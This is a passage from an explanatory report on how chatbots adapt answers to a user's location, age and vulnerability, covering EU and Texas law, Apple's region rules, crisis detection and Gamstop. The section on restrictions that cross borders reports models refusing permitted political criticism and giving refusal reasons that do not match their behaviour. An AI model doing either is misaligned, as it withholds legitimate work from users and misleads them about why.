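Coverage under the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), depends mostly on where a person is. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explains in its *Guidelines 3/2018 on territorial scope* (2019) that the test is whether the person is in the EU when a company offers them a service or monitors their behavior. Citizenship and residence don't matter, so the law can protect a Texan in Berlin.

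However, if a company offers a service only outside the EU, the GDPR does not start to apply because a customer travels to the EU. The law firm HSF Kramer's summary *EDPB adopts final guidelines on GDPR extra-territoriality* (2019) gives the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) example of a news service for people with Australian mobile numbers. The service stays outside the GDPR even if an Australian subscribes while on holiday in Germany. A chatbot sold only to Americans would be in the same position, but one that also seeks German customers probably would not. For a company established in the EU, the customer's location may not matter. In another EDPB example, a French car-sharing app is available only in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia but still has to follow the GDPR.

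Sources differ on whom Texas's age-check law for app stores covers. The Act refers to a person in Texas who creates an account. Apple, quoted in AppleInsider's *Age verification now mandatory for App Store users in Texas*, refers to new Apple accounts in Texas. *Apple's App Store Now Requires Age Verification, But Only In One State* (Greenbaum, 2026) describes a rule for people who live there. The Act's wording seems to cover a Berliner who opens an account during a week in Austin, but a store that relied on home addresses would miss that person.

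Rules about content often depend on where the user is at the time. German criminal law, for example, bans the public display of Nazi symbols, with exceptions for purposes such as art and teaching. Texas has no such ban. If the traveller asks the chatbot for a swastika poster to hang in the window of a holiday flat, German law applies because the window is in Germany.

### What each layer can tell

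The device has the best evidence of where the user physically is. A phone with a clear view of the sky can find its position to within about five metres, according to APNIC Labs' *Where are you?*. iPhones also have a background program that estimates which country they are in. The technical blog post *How iOS Restricts Features by Region* (2024) quotes Apple's manual, which lists the program's inputs as the user's location, the mobile network's country code, nearby Wi-Fi access points, and nearby devices' estimates of their own country. Combining these helps when one is misleading, such as the traveller's American SIM card, which still carries a US code in Berlin.

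Apps and websites more often use the network address. *Report from the IAB Workshop on IP Address Geolocation* (Iyengar, Livingood and Pauly, 2026) estimates that this method is more than 95% accurate for countries and much less accurate for cities. It gives no figure for US states, although many of the new laws depend on which state the user is in. The address shows where traffic enters the internet, which for this user is the employer's gateway in Virginia. Disconnecting from the employer's network might not help, because mobile carriers can also send traffic through a gateway in another region.

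The databases that match IP addresses to places can also be wrong or ambiguous. When an internet company in Asia sells a block of addresses to one in Europe, some databases may keep placing them in Asia for weeks or months. Phones near a border can appear to jump between countries. Iyengar and colleagues also note that an entry may refer to the user, the gateway, the network's equipment or the jurisdiction that regulates the network, and the standard format doesn't show which.

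For the traveller, the evidence looks like this:

| Layer | Evidence | Place it suggests | Precision | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Satellite position | Germany | About five metres | The user, by moving or tampering with the device |
| Operating system | SIM card | United States | Country | The user, by changing the card |
| Operating system | Region setting | United States | Country | The user, in the settings |
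| App store | Billing address | Texas | Street address | The user, though a new country may require a new payment method |
| App store | Storefront | United States | Country | The user, by changing the account's country |
| Application | Declared address | Texas | Whatever the form asks for | The user, by typing another one |
| Application | Network address | Virginia | Good for countries, poor for cities | The employer, or the user with a VPN |
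| Model provider | Network address | Oregon | Good for countries, poor for cities | The developer, by moving the server |
| Model provider | Customer contract | The developer's business address | Exact, but not about the user | The developer |

The device provides the best evidence of where someone is, but the app store account is better evidence of where they live. A model provider behind another company's app has neither kind of evidence unless the developer passes it on. In its own chatbot, the provider has the same evidence as any other app developer.

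### How Apple turns features on by country

Apple already combines evidence of presence and residence to decide which phones get certain features, such as the ability to install rival app stores in the EU, Japan and Brazil. According to Apple's *About alternative app distribution*, the user's account must be set to an eligible country or region, and the user must be physically there. The Texan in Germany meets only the second condition. The phone determines eligibility itself and sends Apple only the result, so Apple does not collect the user's location.

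In January 2024, 9to5Mac's *Here's how Apple will check if your iPhone or iPad is eligible* reported that the list of eligible countries comes from an Apple server. Apple can therefore add a country without updating iOS. Independent researchers have since reconstructed much of the rules file. For each feature, the file lists acceptable combinations of facts, such as billing country, current country and device type. It can also set a grace period for users who stop qualifying.

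The rules differ from one feature to the next. *iOS eligibility features* (2024) found that rival payment apps worked only while the user was in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Apps from rival stores kept receiving updates for 30 days after the user left, which Apple has since extended to 90. An American billing address was enough for links to outside payment pages, wherever the user was. Under those rules, the Texan in Berlin could follow an app's link to an outside payment page but couldn't install a rival store.

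Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, followed another rule when it launched in 2024. *How iOS Restricts Features by Region* found that the phone could not be a model made for the Chinese market, and that Siri had to be set to US English. A phone bought in Shanghai would therefore have failed the check even if it was used in Houston.

### Who keeps the table of rules

Apple's file acts as a policy selector by determining which rules apply to a user. Someone has to write and update such a table. Apple's is fairly simple because each entry turns a feature on or off, and Apple controls the features. A chatbot's table would also need to cover what the model may say, which depends on the app. For example, a rule about therapy might apply to a companion chatbot but not to a spreadsheet assistant.

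Apple gives developers some of the information they need for age checks, through an interface that reports whether regional age rules may apply to a user and, if so, which duties come with them. In *isEligibleForAgeFeatures and different legal requirements for different regions*, a developer explained why a yes or no would not be enough. By the developer's reading, Texas requires an age check every time the app is launched, while Utah, Louisiana and Arizona limit checks to one every 12 months. If that is right, a company can't apply the strictest rule everywhere, because following the Texas rule in Utah would break Utah's.

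It is also unclear which location Apple uses. Its engineer referred to the person's "region and account settings". Another developer asked in *Questions for Declared Age Range Feature* which takes priority if physical location, account location and billing address differ. A reply in the thread *How can an app determine whether a user is in Texas before calling requestAgeRange()?* suggests that Apple uses the legal residence on the account, but it isn't marked as coming from Apple. If the reply is correct, the Texan on holiday remains under Texas's rules.

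A developer may not be able to tell when the interface has located a user in the wrong place. In *Clarification on Declared Age Range Prompt in Texas and Brazil*, a developer reported that the interface marked every test user in both places as ineligible for age checks. The Texas accounts may have been exempt, because Apple applies the law there only to new accounts. But the interface returns the same "false" for an exempt user as for one it has located in the wrong place.

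Laws also change at short notice. Engadget's *Apple introduces age verification for apps in Utah, Louisiana and Australia* reported that Apple planned to start sharing age categories in Utah on May 6, 2026 and in Louisiana on July 1. Neither state's law had taken effect by early July. When an appeals court unblocked Texas's law, anyone maintaining a table of state rules had a week to re-enable the Texas entry.

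Other countries add different kinds of rules. In Brazil, Apple automatically gives an 18+ rating to apps declared to contain loot boxes (purchases with a random prize), according to Biometric Update's *Apple updates Declared Age Range API for national, state-level age assurance laws*. Within the EU, the age at which children can consent to online services' use of their data varies from 13 to 16, so a single entry for "EU" would be too coarse. Participants in the workshop on age restrictions that Nottingham and Thomson describe wanted systems that could combine several jurisdictions' requirements, "possibly down to school level".

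A developer can avoid some of the work of deciding whose rules apply by following a local rule everywhere. California requires chatbot platforms to remind users that they aren't talking to a human (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*). Showing the reminder to everyone barely inconveniences users elsewhere, and the developer doesn't need to know who is in California. But applying Germany's ban on Nazi symbols everywhere would restrict speech in countries that have no such ban.

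For rules that do need a location, the developer is usually best placed to choose the policy, because it knows what its app does. With the user's permission, it can get the country or state from the device and tell the model which rules to follow. But a small developer can't track the laws of fifty states and dozens of countries, so it would probably have to buy a table of them from a specialist or use one that the model provider maintains. If it used the provider's table, it would still have to send the user's jurisdiction with each request, or the provider might apply Oregon's rules to someone in Germany.

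### How model providers adapt answers by country

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets rules for how far ChatGPT may change from one country to another. Localization can affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT is supposed to state in each affected response what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI was also testing a version for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum.

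OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does not let localization override its firmer principles "except as it relates to legal compliance". A government that wants different answers can therefore pass a law, and the user then gets only a notice that something is missing. OpenAI commits to giving this notice in its own consumer products. It encourages developers who use its models to do the same but doesn't require it, so the chatbot on the traveller's phone might omit something without a notice.

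The United Arab Emirates may test these limits. Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was adapting ChatGPT for the country's government, possibly with content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. That would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to leave the balance of facts unchanged, although OpenAI made that promise about consumer products. Other users in the UAE would keep the global ChatGPT, with changes where local law prohibits content, and would be told when this happens.

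xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, took a more direct approach after people used it to create sexualized images of women and children. In January 2026, X, the social network that hosts Grok, said it now blocked users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as the German broadcaster DW reported. The next day, the Associated Press could still generate images of people in bikinis from a free account based in California, according to Kurtenbach. The block may have failed, or X may not have counted California among those jurisdictions. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing X's table.

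### Restrictions that cross borders

The main objection to adapting answers by country is that it gives governments a way to shape what people read and write. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) suggests that government restrictions on speech may already affect people outside the countries that impose them. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked 10 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems criticizing governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about places that restrict speech and 14% of requests about more permissive ones.

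The difference depended on the country that the request was about. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, mostly to servers in the United States, so the models were not simply applying the law of the user's location. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the King of Thailand and cited Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to the monarchy.

The study does not show that governments caused the refusals, and it used only a small number of prompts. The Oversight Board says the difference could come from training data, the way companies align their models, deliberate restrictions, or a combination. It also warns that a model's stated reason for refusing is not reliable evidence of the real one. Some models cited a general policy against criticizing named leaders, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles.

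Better location data would solve only part of this problem. Data placing the user in Australia would give the model less reason to cite Thai law, but it wouldn't show whether the user planned to take the flyer to Bangkok. And if the caution comes from training, the model may refuse wherever the user is.

The Oversight Board wants AI companies to publish how they respond to government requests that affect their models' output. It also wants them to tell users when a legal restriction has changed an answer, and to name the restriction and the jurisdiction. Such a notice could also expose location errors. If the chatbot told the traveller in Berlin that it was following Virginia's law, the traveller would know the chatbot had the wrong location.

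## Vulnerability: a fact that no document certifies

A wrong location can also give someone in a crisis the wrong helpline. When a chat on Claude.ai suggests suicidal thoughts, Anthropic shows a banner with local services, such as the 988 Lifeline in the United States or the Samaritans in the UK. The user's location determines which helpline is useful, but often only the conversation shows that the user needs one. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT before her death, but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her phone's operating system and app store had no information about those thoughts to pass on.

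### Conditions, states and circumstances

Some vulnerabilities are lasting conditions, such as an intellectual disability or an eating disorder. Others are passing states, such as a suicidal crisis or an episode of mania, which may begin and end within days or weeks. Still others arise from circumstances such as debt or bereavement, and the person may be healthy.

Different vulnerabilities call for different responses. A person with an intellectual disability may want shorter sentences in every conversation. Someone in a manic episode needs a model that doesn't encourage a plan to sell their house, but only until the episode passes. Someone in debt may need extra care with questions about loans but not about recipes.

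An operating system can sort users by age because each person belongs to exactly one age bracket and moves to the next on a predictable date. But a person can be bereaved, in debt and recovering from anorexia at once, and none of these vulnerabilities begins or ends on a predictable date. Nottingham and Thomson describe device-based enforcement as relying on a one-time verification, which can't record a suicidal crisis that begins two years later.

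A setup screen could at least ask about lasting conditions, such as eating disorders. But many people with eating disorders have no diagnosis or don't think of themselves as ill, and those who know they are ill may not want every app on the phone to know. A doctor's letter could prove a diagnosis, but it wouldn't show how the person is doing this week.

### How chatbots detect distress

Companies mostly look for distress in the conversation itself. Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude.ai chats that flags possible suicidal thoughts, as well as fiction about suicide or self-harm. When it flags a chat, a banner appears with contacts supplied by ThroughLine, which maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries.

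A single message is often not enough to tell whether a user is vulnerable. "Yes" could answer a question about dinner or one about suicide. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of AI companions, used Gemini 3 to label users' messages by the kind of distress they showed. The model was instructed to read the four previous turns first, partly to check whether the user was role-playing.

OpenAI now also looks beyond the current chat for risk that emerges over time. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates that include safety summaries, which carry safety-related context from earlier conversations into later ones for a limited period.

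A company can change which model replies when it detects distress. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI said these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently.

The company can also alert another person. Since May 2026, OpenAI has let adults nominate a trusted contact, who must accept the role. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the steps that follow:

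1. Automated monitoring flags a conversation about self-harm as a possible serious safety concern.
2. ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to reach out first.
3. Trained reviewers examine the case, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a brief notice that self-harm came up, without any of the conversation.

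An hour may be hard to achieve. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive similar alerts, but the alerts did poorly in an outside test in October 2026. For the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of such conversations.

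OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating the alerts can take hours, so most of the tests may have ended too early. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese article that relays Reuters, reports both positions. If the testers are right, OpenAI may be waiting for more evidence before it alerts a family. This would reduce false alarms but also miss a teenager whose first conversation on the subject is the dangerous one.

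### How common the signs are and how well models respond

OpenAI published its most detailed figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The table shows the estimated share of weekly users with each sign, and how often GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted, before and after an update.

| Sign in the conversation | Weekly users | Score before | Score after |
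|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that the 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users who showed signs of suicidal planning or intent came to 1.2 million people when ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. By September 2026, it had more than a billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the share has stayed the same, about 1.5 million people now show such signs each week.

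Rare signs are hard to count and act on. Suppose 15 of every 10,000 users show signs of suicidal planning, and a classifier catches 14 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 100 people by mistake, so roughly seven of every eight flags would be wrong. OpenAI makes the same point about its own system, comparing it to a test for a rare disease, and says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect enough real cases.

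The scores in the table come from automated graders, which applied OpenAI's own standards to more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations for each sign. Mental health clinicians also compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o and found that the updated model gave 39 to 52% fewer undesirable replies. The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77% of the time. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that develops guidance for the industry, notes that companies have not agreed on how to identify suicidal thoughts. One company's 91% therefore can't be compared directly with another's.

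Anthropic's figures from December 2025 show that long conversations are harder for its models to handle. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of scenarios that ran over several turns. Its predecessor, Opus 4.1, did so in 56% of those scenarios. Anthropic ran these tests without the system prompt it uses on Claude.ai, so they are a better guide to how the model behaves in another company's product than on Claude.ai.

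Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, published a much larger independent test in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and used automated judges to score the models' responses. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for older ones such as GPT-4o. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, but they still helped with some practical tasks, such as writing a story that seemed to be about the user's own suicide.

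Transluce also compared consumer chatbots with the same companies' APIs and found that the chatbots were not generally safer, except that they displayed crisis resources. This is fairly good news for the calorie app, since most of the protection seems to come with the model, though the app's developer would still have to add a banner with crisis resources.

Better detection alone would not fix cases where a model recognizes distress but doesn't respond usefully. *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, uses three AI judges calibrated against clinicians' ratings. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, reports that in about 35% of test conversations, leading models recognized the user's distress but did not refer them to help such as a suicide hotline. The Youth AI Safety Institute similarly found that ChatGPT's teenage version missed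 more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers thought necessary.

Signs of an eating disorder can look like ordinary health goals. Mpathic, a company that tests AI systems, had 50 clinicians design 300 role-played conversations about suicide, and built a separate test in which users described disordered eating as dieting, discipline or fitness. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the six models handled explicit suicide risk better than less obvious cases. All six did worse on eating disorders, according to a company press release carried by WBOC. Several of the models are now about a year old, but the calorie app is still a hard place to detect an eating disorder, because nearly everyone there talks about eating less.

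### Gamstop: a flag that companies must honor

If users could record a vulnerability themselves and every service had to respect it, a company would not have to guess who is vulnerable. Britain does this for gambling. Gamstop, a not-for-profit organization launched in 2018, holds a national register of people who have asked online gambling companies to turn them away. Most of its board members are independent of the industry.

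A person who registers with Gamstop chooses six months, one year, five years, or five years with automatic renewal, as Lottery Daily's *Gamstop hits all targets since inception as charity prepares for new chapter* (2025) explains. They can't cancel before the period ends. Since 2020, every company with a British online gambling licence has had to check its customers against the register and refuse those on it. Gamstop (2026) reported 614,738 people on the register in July, more than half of them for the five-year maximum.

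Nobody has to prove that they have a gambling problem to join Gamstop. Self-declaration is much safer here than it is for age, because a 15-year-old gains access by claiming to be 18, while someone who joins Gamstop unnecessarily only loses access to gambling.

Most users say the scheme helps. In the first independent evaluation, which Gamstop published, 82% said they had stopped or reduced their gambling since registering. Gamstop (2024) reports that 74% were satisfied in a later evaluation by the research company Ipsos. These figures are self-reported, and people who register have already decided to cut back, so they don't show how much of the change the register caused. Credit Connect's *78% say of GAMSTOP users say it delivers results* reports that Ipsos found the greatest benefit among people with "a sustained commitment" to gambling less, rather than those who wanted a break.

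The register works only at companies that check it. According to SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* (2025), about 8% of its users have bet with unlicensed operators, some of which advertise themselves as "non-Gamstop" casinos. Focus Gaming News' *UK Gamstop self-exclusion scheme* notes that the Ipsos report included a call for the government and the regulator to do more against such sites.

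Charities have also added protection on the user's own device. GamCare's *TalkBanStop Evaluation Report* (2026) describes a partnership that combines the register with personal support and Gamban, software that blocks gambling sites. This blocking doesn't depend on the gambling company's cooperation.

### What would transfer to AI

A gambling company that finds a customer on the register has one decision to make, but a chatbot that receives the flag "eating disorder" has to make hundreds, about recipes, exercise, biology homework and a friend's diet. A flag that names a limit would be easier to honor and would reveal less than a diagnosis. If a user could set "no calorie targets or weight-loss plans" on their phone, the calorie app could put that instruction in the system prompt.

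Gamstop identifies people by matching personal details that gambling companies already have to collect and verify. Many people use chatbots under a nickname or without an account, so a central register would require AI companies to identify all of them, including the great majority who had never joined it. The phone could instead store the flag and pass it to apps, as phones will do with age in California. Each app would receive the limit without the user's name, though an app that already knew the name could connect the two.

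Coverage would be worse than in gambling. Britain can take away a gambling company's licence, but anyone can download an open model and run it without a licence. A developer whose app sits between the phone and the model may also never pass the flag on.

A flag set in advance suits lasting conditions best. Someone in a manic episode may feel better than ever and see no reason to restrict anything, but the same person could choose restrictions while well. OpenAI's Trusted Contact already works partly this way, because the user chooses the contact in advance and the software looks for the crisis later, but it covers only self-harm. A person with bipolar disorder might want a similar arrangement for mania, in which a sister checks in if the person's messages become grandiose and they stop sleeping.

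Gamstop's rule against cancelling early would be harder to copy. Losing access to gambling for six months does little harm, but a person recovering from an eating disorder may need help next month with a calorie target from their dietitian. A delay of a day or two before a limit comes off would protect against impulsive decisions without locking anyone in for months.

### Keeping the fact inside the conversation

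The conversation's great advantage in a suicidal crisis is that it is current. A user who felt desperate in March and has recovered by June doesn't carry a label into every app. The conversation can also show what the distress is about. The company already has the text, so nobody has to create a new record or share information with the phone, the app store or other apps.

This last advantage depends on what the company does with its judgment. A model that answers a sad message gently stores nothing new. A safety summary, an alert log or a flag on the account is a new record, and it can affect how the model treats the user in later conversations that have nothing to do with the crisis. OpenAI reduces this problem by limiting how long its summaries last. But summaries are useful because without them the model would have no access to a suicidal message once the user opened a new chat.

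The model can also be wrong. *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) used linear probes to read models' internal estimates of a user's distress on a three-level scale. The estimates matched human labels 56.8% of the time and tended to be too high. Some of the disagreement arose because the human labels described whole posts, while the probes were applied to single turns.

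A false alarm can itself do harm. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations, including chats with an AI therapist named Ash, told an AI judge that flagging someone who is not suicidal is "jarring and distressing" and damages trust. A person who writes "this job is killing me" and gets a hotline number may decide not to mention anything personal again, even if they are in real distress the next time.

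Users may not know that the software has assessed them. A crisis banner is visible, and a user who finds it absurd can ignore it or object. If the company silently switches to a more cautious model, the user may notice only that the answers have become stiffer, and can't correct a mistake they don't know about. Companies could avoid much of this by making the response visible, for example by having the model mention what prompted the caution and ask whether it has understood correctly. But a person with paranoid delusions may be frightened to learn that the software has been assessing them.

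### Health data and exploitation under EU law

The GDPR bars companies from processing health data unless an exception applies. Health data includes any personal data that reveals something about a person's physical or mental health. For a chatbot, the most obvious exception is the user's explicit consent to a specific purpose. Another exception allows processing to protect someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and a user who is typing messages can usually consent.

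In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR's special protection for sensitive data also covers data that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. The case concerned officials' public declarations, which named their partners and so could reveal their sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a label such as "possible suicidal intent" on an account is very probably health data, even if the classifier was mistaken. A flag for an eating disorder on a phone would also be health data, and every app that received it would need its own legal basis for using it. Data about debt or bereavement is not health data, but the GDPR's ordinary rules still cover it.

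This law still applies if the fact stays inside the conversation, because the company processes the messages. But the company avoids creating a second piece of health data that it must justify, secure and eventually delete. European users can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, including a stored label, but they have to suspect that the label exists.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, if this materially distorts the person's behavior and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the company did not intend the distortion. It could cover a shopping assistant that pushes expensive credit on users who mention missing a rent payment.

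The ban fits lasting conditions and some circumstances better than passing states. The Act uses an EU definition of disability that refers to long-term impairments, including mental ones. A years-long eating disorder may qualify as a disability, but a recent suicidal crisis may not, and bereavement is not obviously a "social or economic situation". A companion chatbot that exploited a user's grief to sell a subscription might break the Act's separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques, which doesn't require the user to belong to a vulnerable group.

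Neither ban requires a company to find out who is vulnerable. It is hard to accuse a company of exploiting a user's debts if its chatbot never detects them and recommends the same loan to everyone. Any duty to detect vulnerability must therefore come from other rules, such as the chatbot laws that require a response to suicidal messages.

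## Coarseness: how finely a signal lets a model adapt

The fewer distinctions a signal makes between users, the coarser it is. California's age signal has four possible values, so an app that knows nothing else about its users can treat them in at most four different ways. A signal with *k* values supports at most *k* treatments, because the app has no basis for answering two users with the same value differently.

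The limit applies to users who send the same message. A model with one system prompt for all teenagers still answers a question about algebra differently from one about vodka, and it may pick up clues to a user's age from the conversation. But if a 13-year-old and a 15-year-old both ask for a 900-calorie diet and reveal nothing else, California's signal can't help the model tell them apart.

### How much four brackets can carry

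Information theory measures this limit in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two such questions can separate four groups and three can separate eight, so a signal with *k* values carries at most log₂(*k*) bits on average. The four brackets in the text on CalMatters carry at most two bits.

A signal usually carries less information than its maximum, which it reaches only when all its values are equally common. If 85% of an app's users are adults and 5% fall into each of the three younger brackets, the signal carries an average of about 0.85 bits, the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over the four brackets, where *p* is each bracket's share of users. For most users, the signal only confirms what the developer would have guessed. It can still be very useful, because the few users it singles out are the ones the rules are meant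 to protect.

A layer can merge the values it receives, but it can't separate users whom an earlier layer has merged unless it has another source of information. For example, California separates users aged 13 to 15 from those aged 16 and 17, but OpenAI places everyone from 13 to 17 in ChatGPT for Teens. If the model receives only that category, the phone's more precise age signal makes no difference to the answer.

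Where age brackets begin and end also matters. Suppose a country lets children consent to the use of their data at 14. An app that receives only "13 to 15" must either treat 14- and 15-year-olds as too young to consent or treat 13-year-olds as old enough.

Merging age brackets is sometimes reasonable. A company can test one teenage mode more thoroughly than two, and if a model would give both brackets the same answers, distinguishing them doesn't justify the privacy lost by collecting that information.

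### What a split at 16 gains

To see how much a finer age bracket can help, suppose the right level of protection falls steadily between a user's 13th and 18th birthdays, and users' ages are spread evenly over those five years. Each level then suits one age, so the level that suits a 15-year-old gives a 13-year-old too little protection and a 17-year-old too much. Let each user's error be the square of the difference, in years, between their real age and the age that their level of protection suits. One two-year miss then counts as much as four one-year misses.

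If the signal gives only a single five-year bracket, the model does best to treat every user in it as the midpoint age, 15½. When ages are spread evenly over *L* years, the average squared distance from the midpoint is *L*²/12, so the average squared error for this bracket is 25/12, or about 2.08.

Now split the bracket at 16. The younger group covers three years and contains three-fifths of the users, and its best treatment suits someone of 14½. The older group covers two years and contains two-fifths of the users, and its best treatment suits someone who has just turned 17. The average error becomes:

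(3/5)(9/12) + (2/5)(4/12) ≈ 0.58

That one split reduces the error by 1.5, or 72%. Going from two brackets to five one-year brackets would reduce it by only another 0.5, to about 0.08. A single split exactly in the middle would leave 0.52, so under these assumptions California's boundary is close to the best one. On Apple's interface, a developer who needs boundaries at 13 and 18 has just one left, so the lowest error available there is 0.58.

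If a product merges the two groups again, the error returns to 2.08, however precise the phone's signal was. The numbers depend on the assumption that the need for protection falls steadily with age. If it changed abruptly at 16, a single boundary at 16 would leave no error, and a boundary at 14 would leave a lot.

### A need that age doesn't reveal

Now suppose that, at every age from 13 to 18, one teenager in ten has an eating disorder and needs the protection that would suit someone five years younger. An app that can't tell who has the disorder minimizes its average squared error by treating everyone as half a year younger than they are. It is half a year too cautious with nine users in ten and four and a half years too lenient with the tenth. The average squared error is 0.9 × 0.5² + 0.1 × 4.5², or 2.25.

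This error adds to any error left by the age bracket. Finer age brackets would not reduce it, because in this example the users with the disorder are the same ages as everyone else.

| What the app knows about a teenager | Error from age | Error from the eating disorder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that they are 13 to 17 | 2.08 | 2.25 | 4.33 |
| Whether they are under 16 | 0.58 | 2.25 | 2.83 |
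| Their exact age | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Whether they have an eating disorder | 2.08 | 0 | 2.08 |
| Whether they are under 16 and whether they have an eating disorder | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |

A yes-or-no flag for the disorder does slightly better here than an exact birth date, although it carries less than half a bit because it is "no" for nine users in ten and so usually easy to guess. The number of bits limits how many distinctions a signal can make, but the signal helps only if those distinctions change what the model should say.

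In reality, eating disorders are more common at some ages than others, so an age bracket would give a little information about whether a user has one. The flag would also have to exist and be correct.

### Do models give safer answers when they know more?

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, tested how facts about a user affect the quality of a model's answers. They used 14,000 scenarios on subjects such as health, money and relationships, half from Reddit posts and half synthetic. Each scenario had a question and a profile of up to ten facts about the user, such as age, job and emotional state. Six models, including GPT-4o, answered the question with and without the profile. GPT-4o then scored the answers from 1 to 5, always with the profile in view. The average score was 2.79 without the profile and 4.00 with it.

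The researchers compared GPT-4o's scores with human ratings for 350 cases and found a close match. But the score combined attention to risk with empathy and fit to the user. A model that has read the profile can do better on empathy and fit by mentioning the user's circumstances, even if its advice is no safer. The result therefore probably overstates how much safety improved.

To find out which facts helped most, the researchers gave the model one fact at a time in 1,000 of the scenarios:

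| Fact given to the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.12 |
| Gender | 3.33 |
| Age | 3.43 |
| Profession | 3.43 |
| Economic situation | 3.50 |
| Physical health | 3.50 |
| Education | 3.53 |
| Marital status | 3.67 |
| History of self-harm | 3.83 |
| Emotional state | 3.90 |
| Mental health | 3.97 |

Mental health raised the score by 0.85 and age by only 0.31, which fits the eating disorder example. But this doesn't show that age is unimportant for children, because the synthetic profiles only covered ages 18 and up. The difference between 25 and 45 usually matters less to a safe answer than the difference between 13 and 25.

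Which facts are most useful also depends on the question. For 50 scenarios, Wu and colleagues tried all 120 combinations of three facts. Choosing the best combination for each scenario worked better than always giving the model the user's emotional state, mental health and history of self-harm. A short form that users fill in once, when they set up a phone, can't adapt to the question.

Human rankings support the same conclusion. Kempermann and colleagues also had their health and finance professionals rank 14 facts by their importance for safe advice. Age did not come first in any of the eight subjects, though it came second for dieting. Income came first in all four financial subjects. In health, health status came first for dieting and mental health, and family situation came first for substance use and caregiving. Only ten people ranked the facts for each subject, and they agreed far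 more about debt than about substance use.

One of the study's invented users shows why health status can matter more than age. She is 17, has recently regained weight after anorexia, and asks how someone could lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. A model told her to weigh herself once or twice a week, measure her waist and eat less than she burns. It mentioned a history of disordered eating only in a closing warning. This is reasonable advice for a generic adult, but regular weighing could trigger a relapse in someone recovering from anorexia.

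An age bracket of 16 to 17 might have made the model more careful with her. When she turns 18, the signal will change to "adult", but her risk of relapse will be much the same as the day before.

Users might supply some of these facts themselves. In the study, a separate group of regular chatbot users said which facts they would mention when seeking advice. In health, an average of 4.5 of their top five facts were also in the professionals' top five. In practice, though, people may reveal less than they said they would.

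For highly vulnerable users, adding the five facts about them that professionals considered most relevant closed about half to three-fifths of the gap between the generic and user-specific safety scores in finance. In health, it closed only a little over a third of the gap for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Models that have the right fact and don't use it

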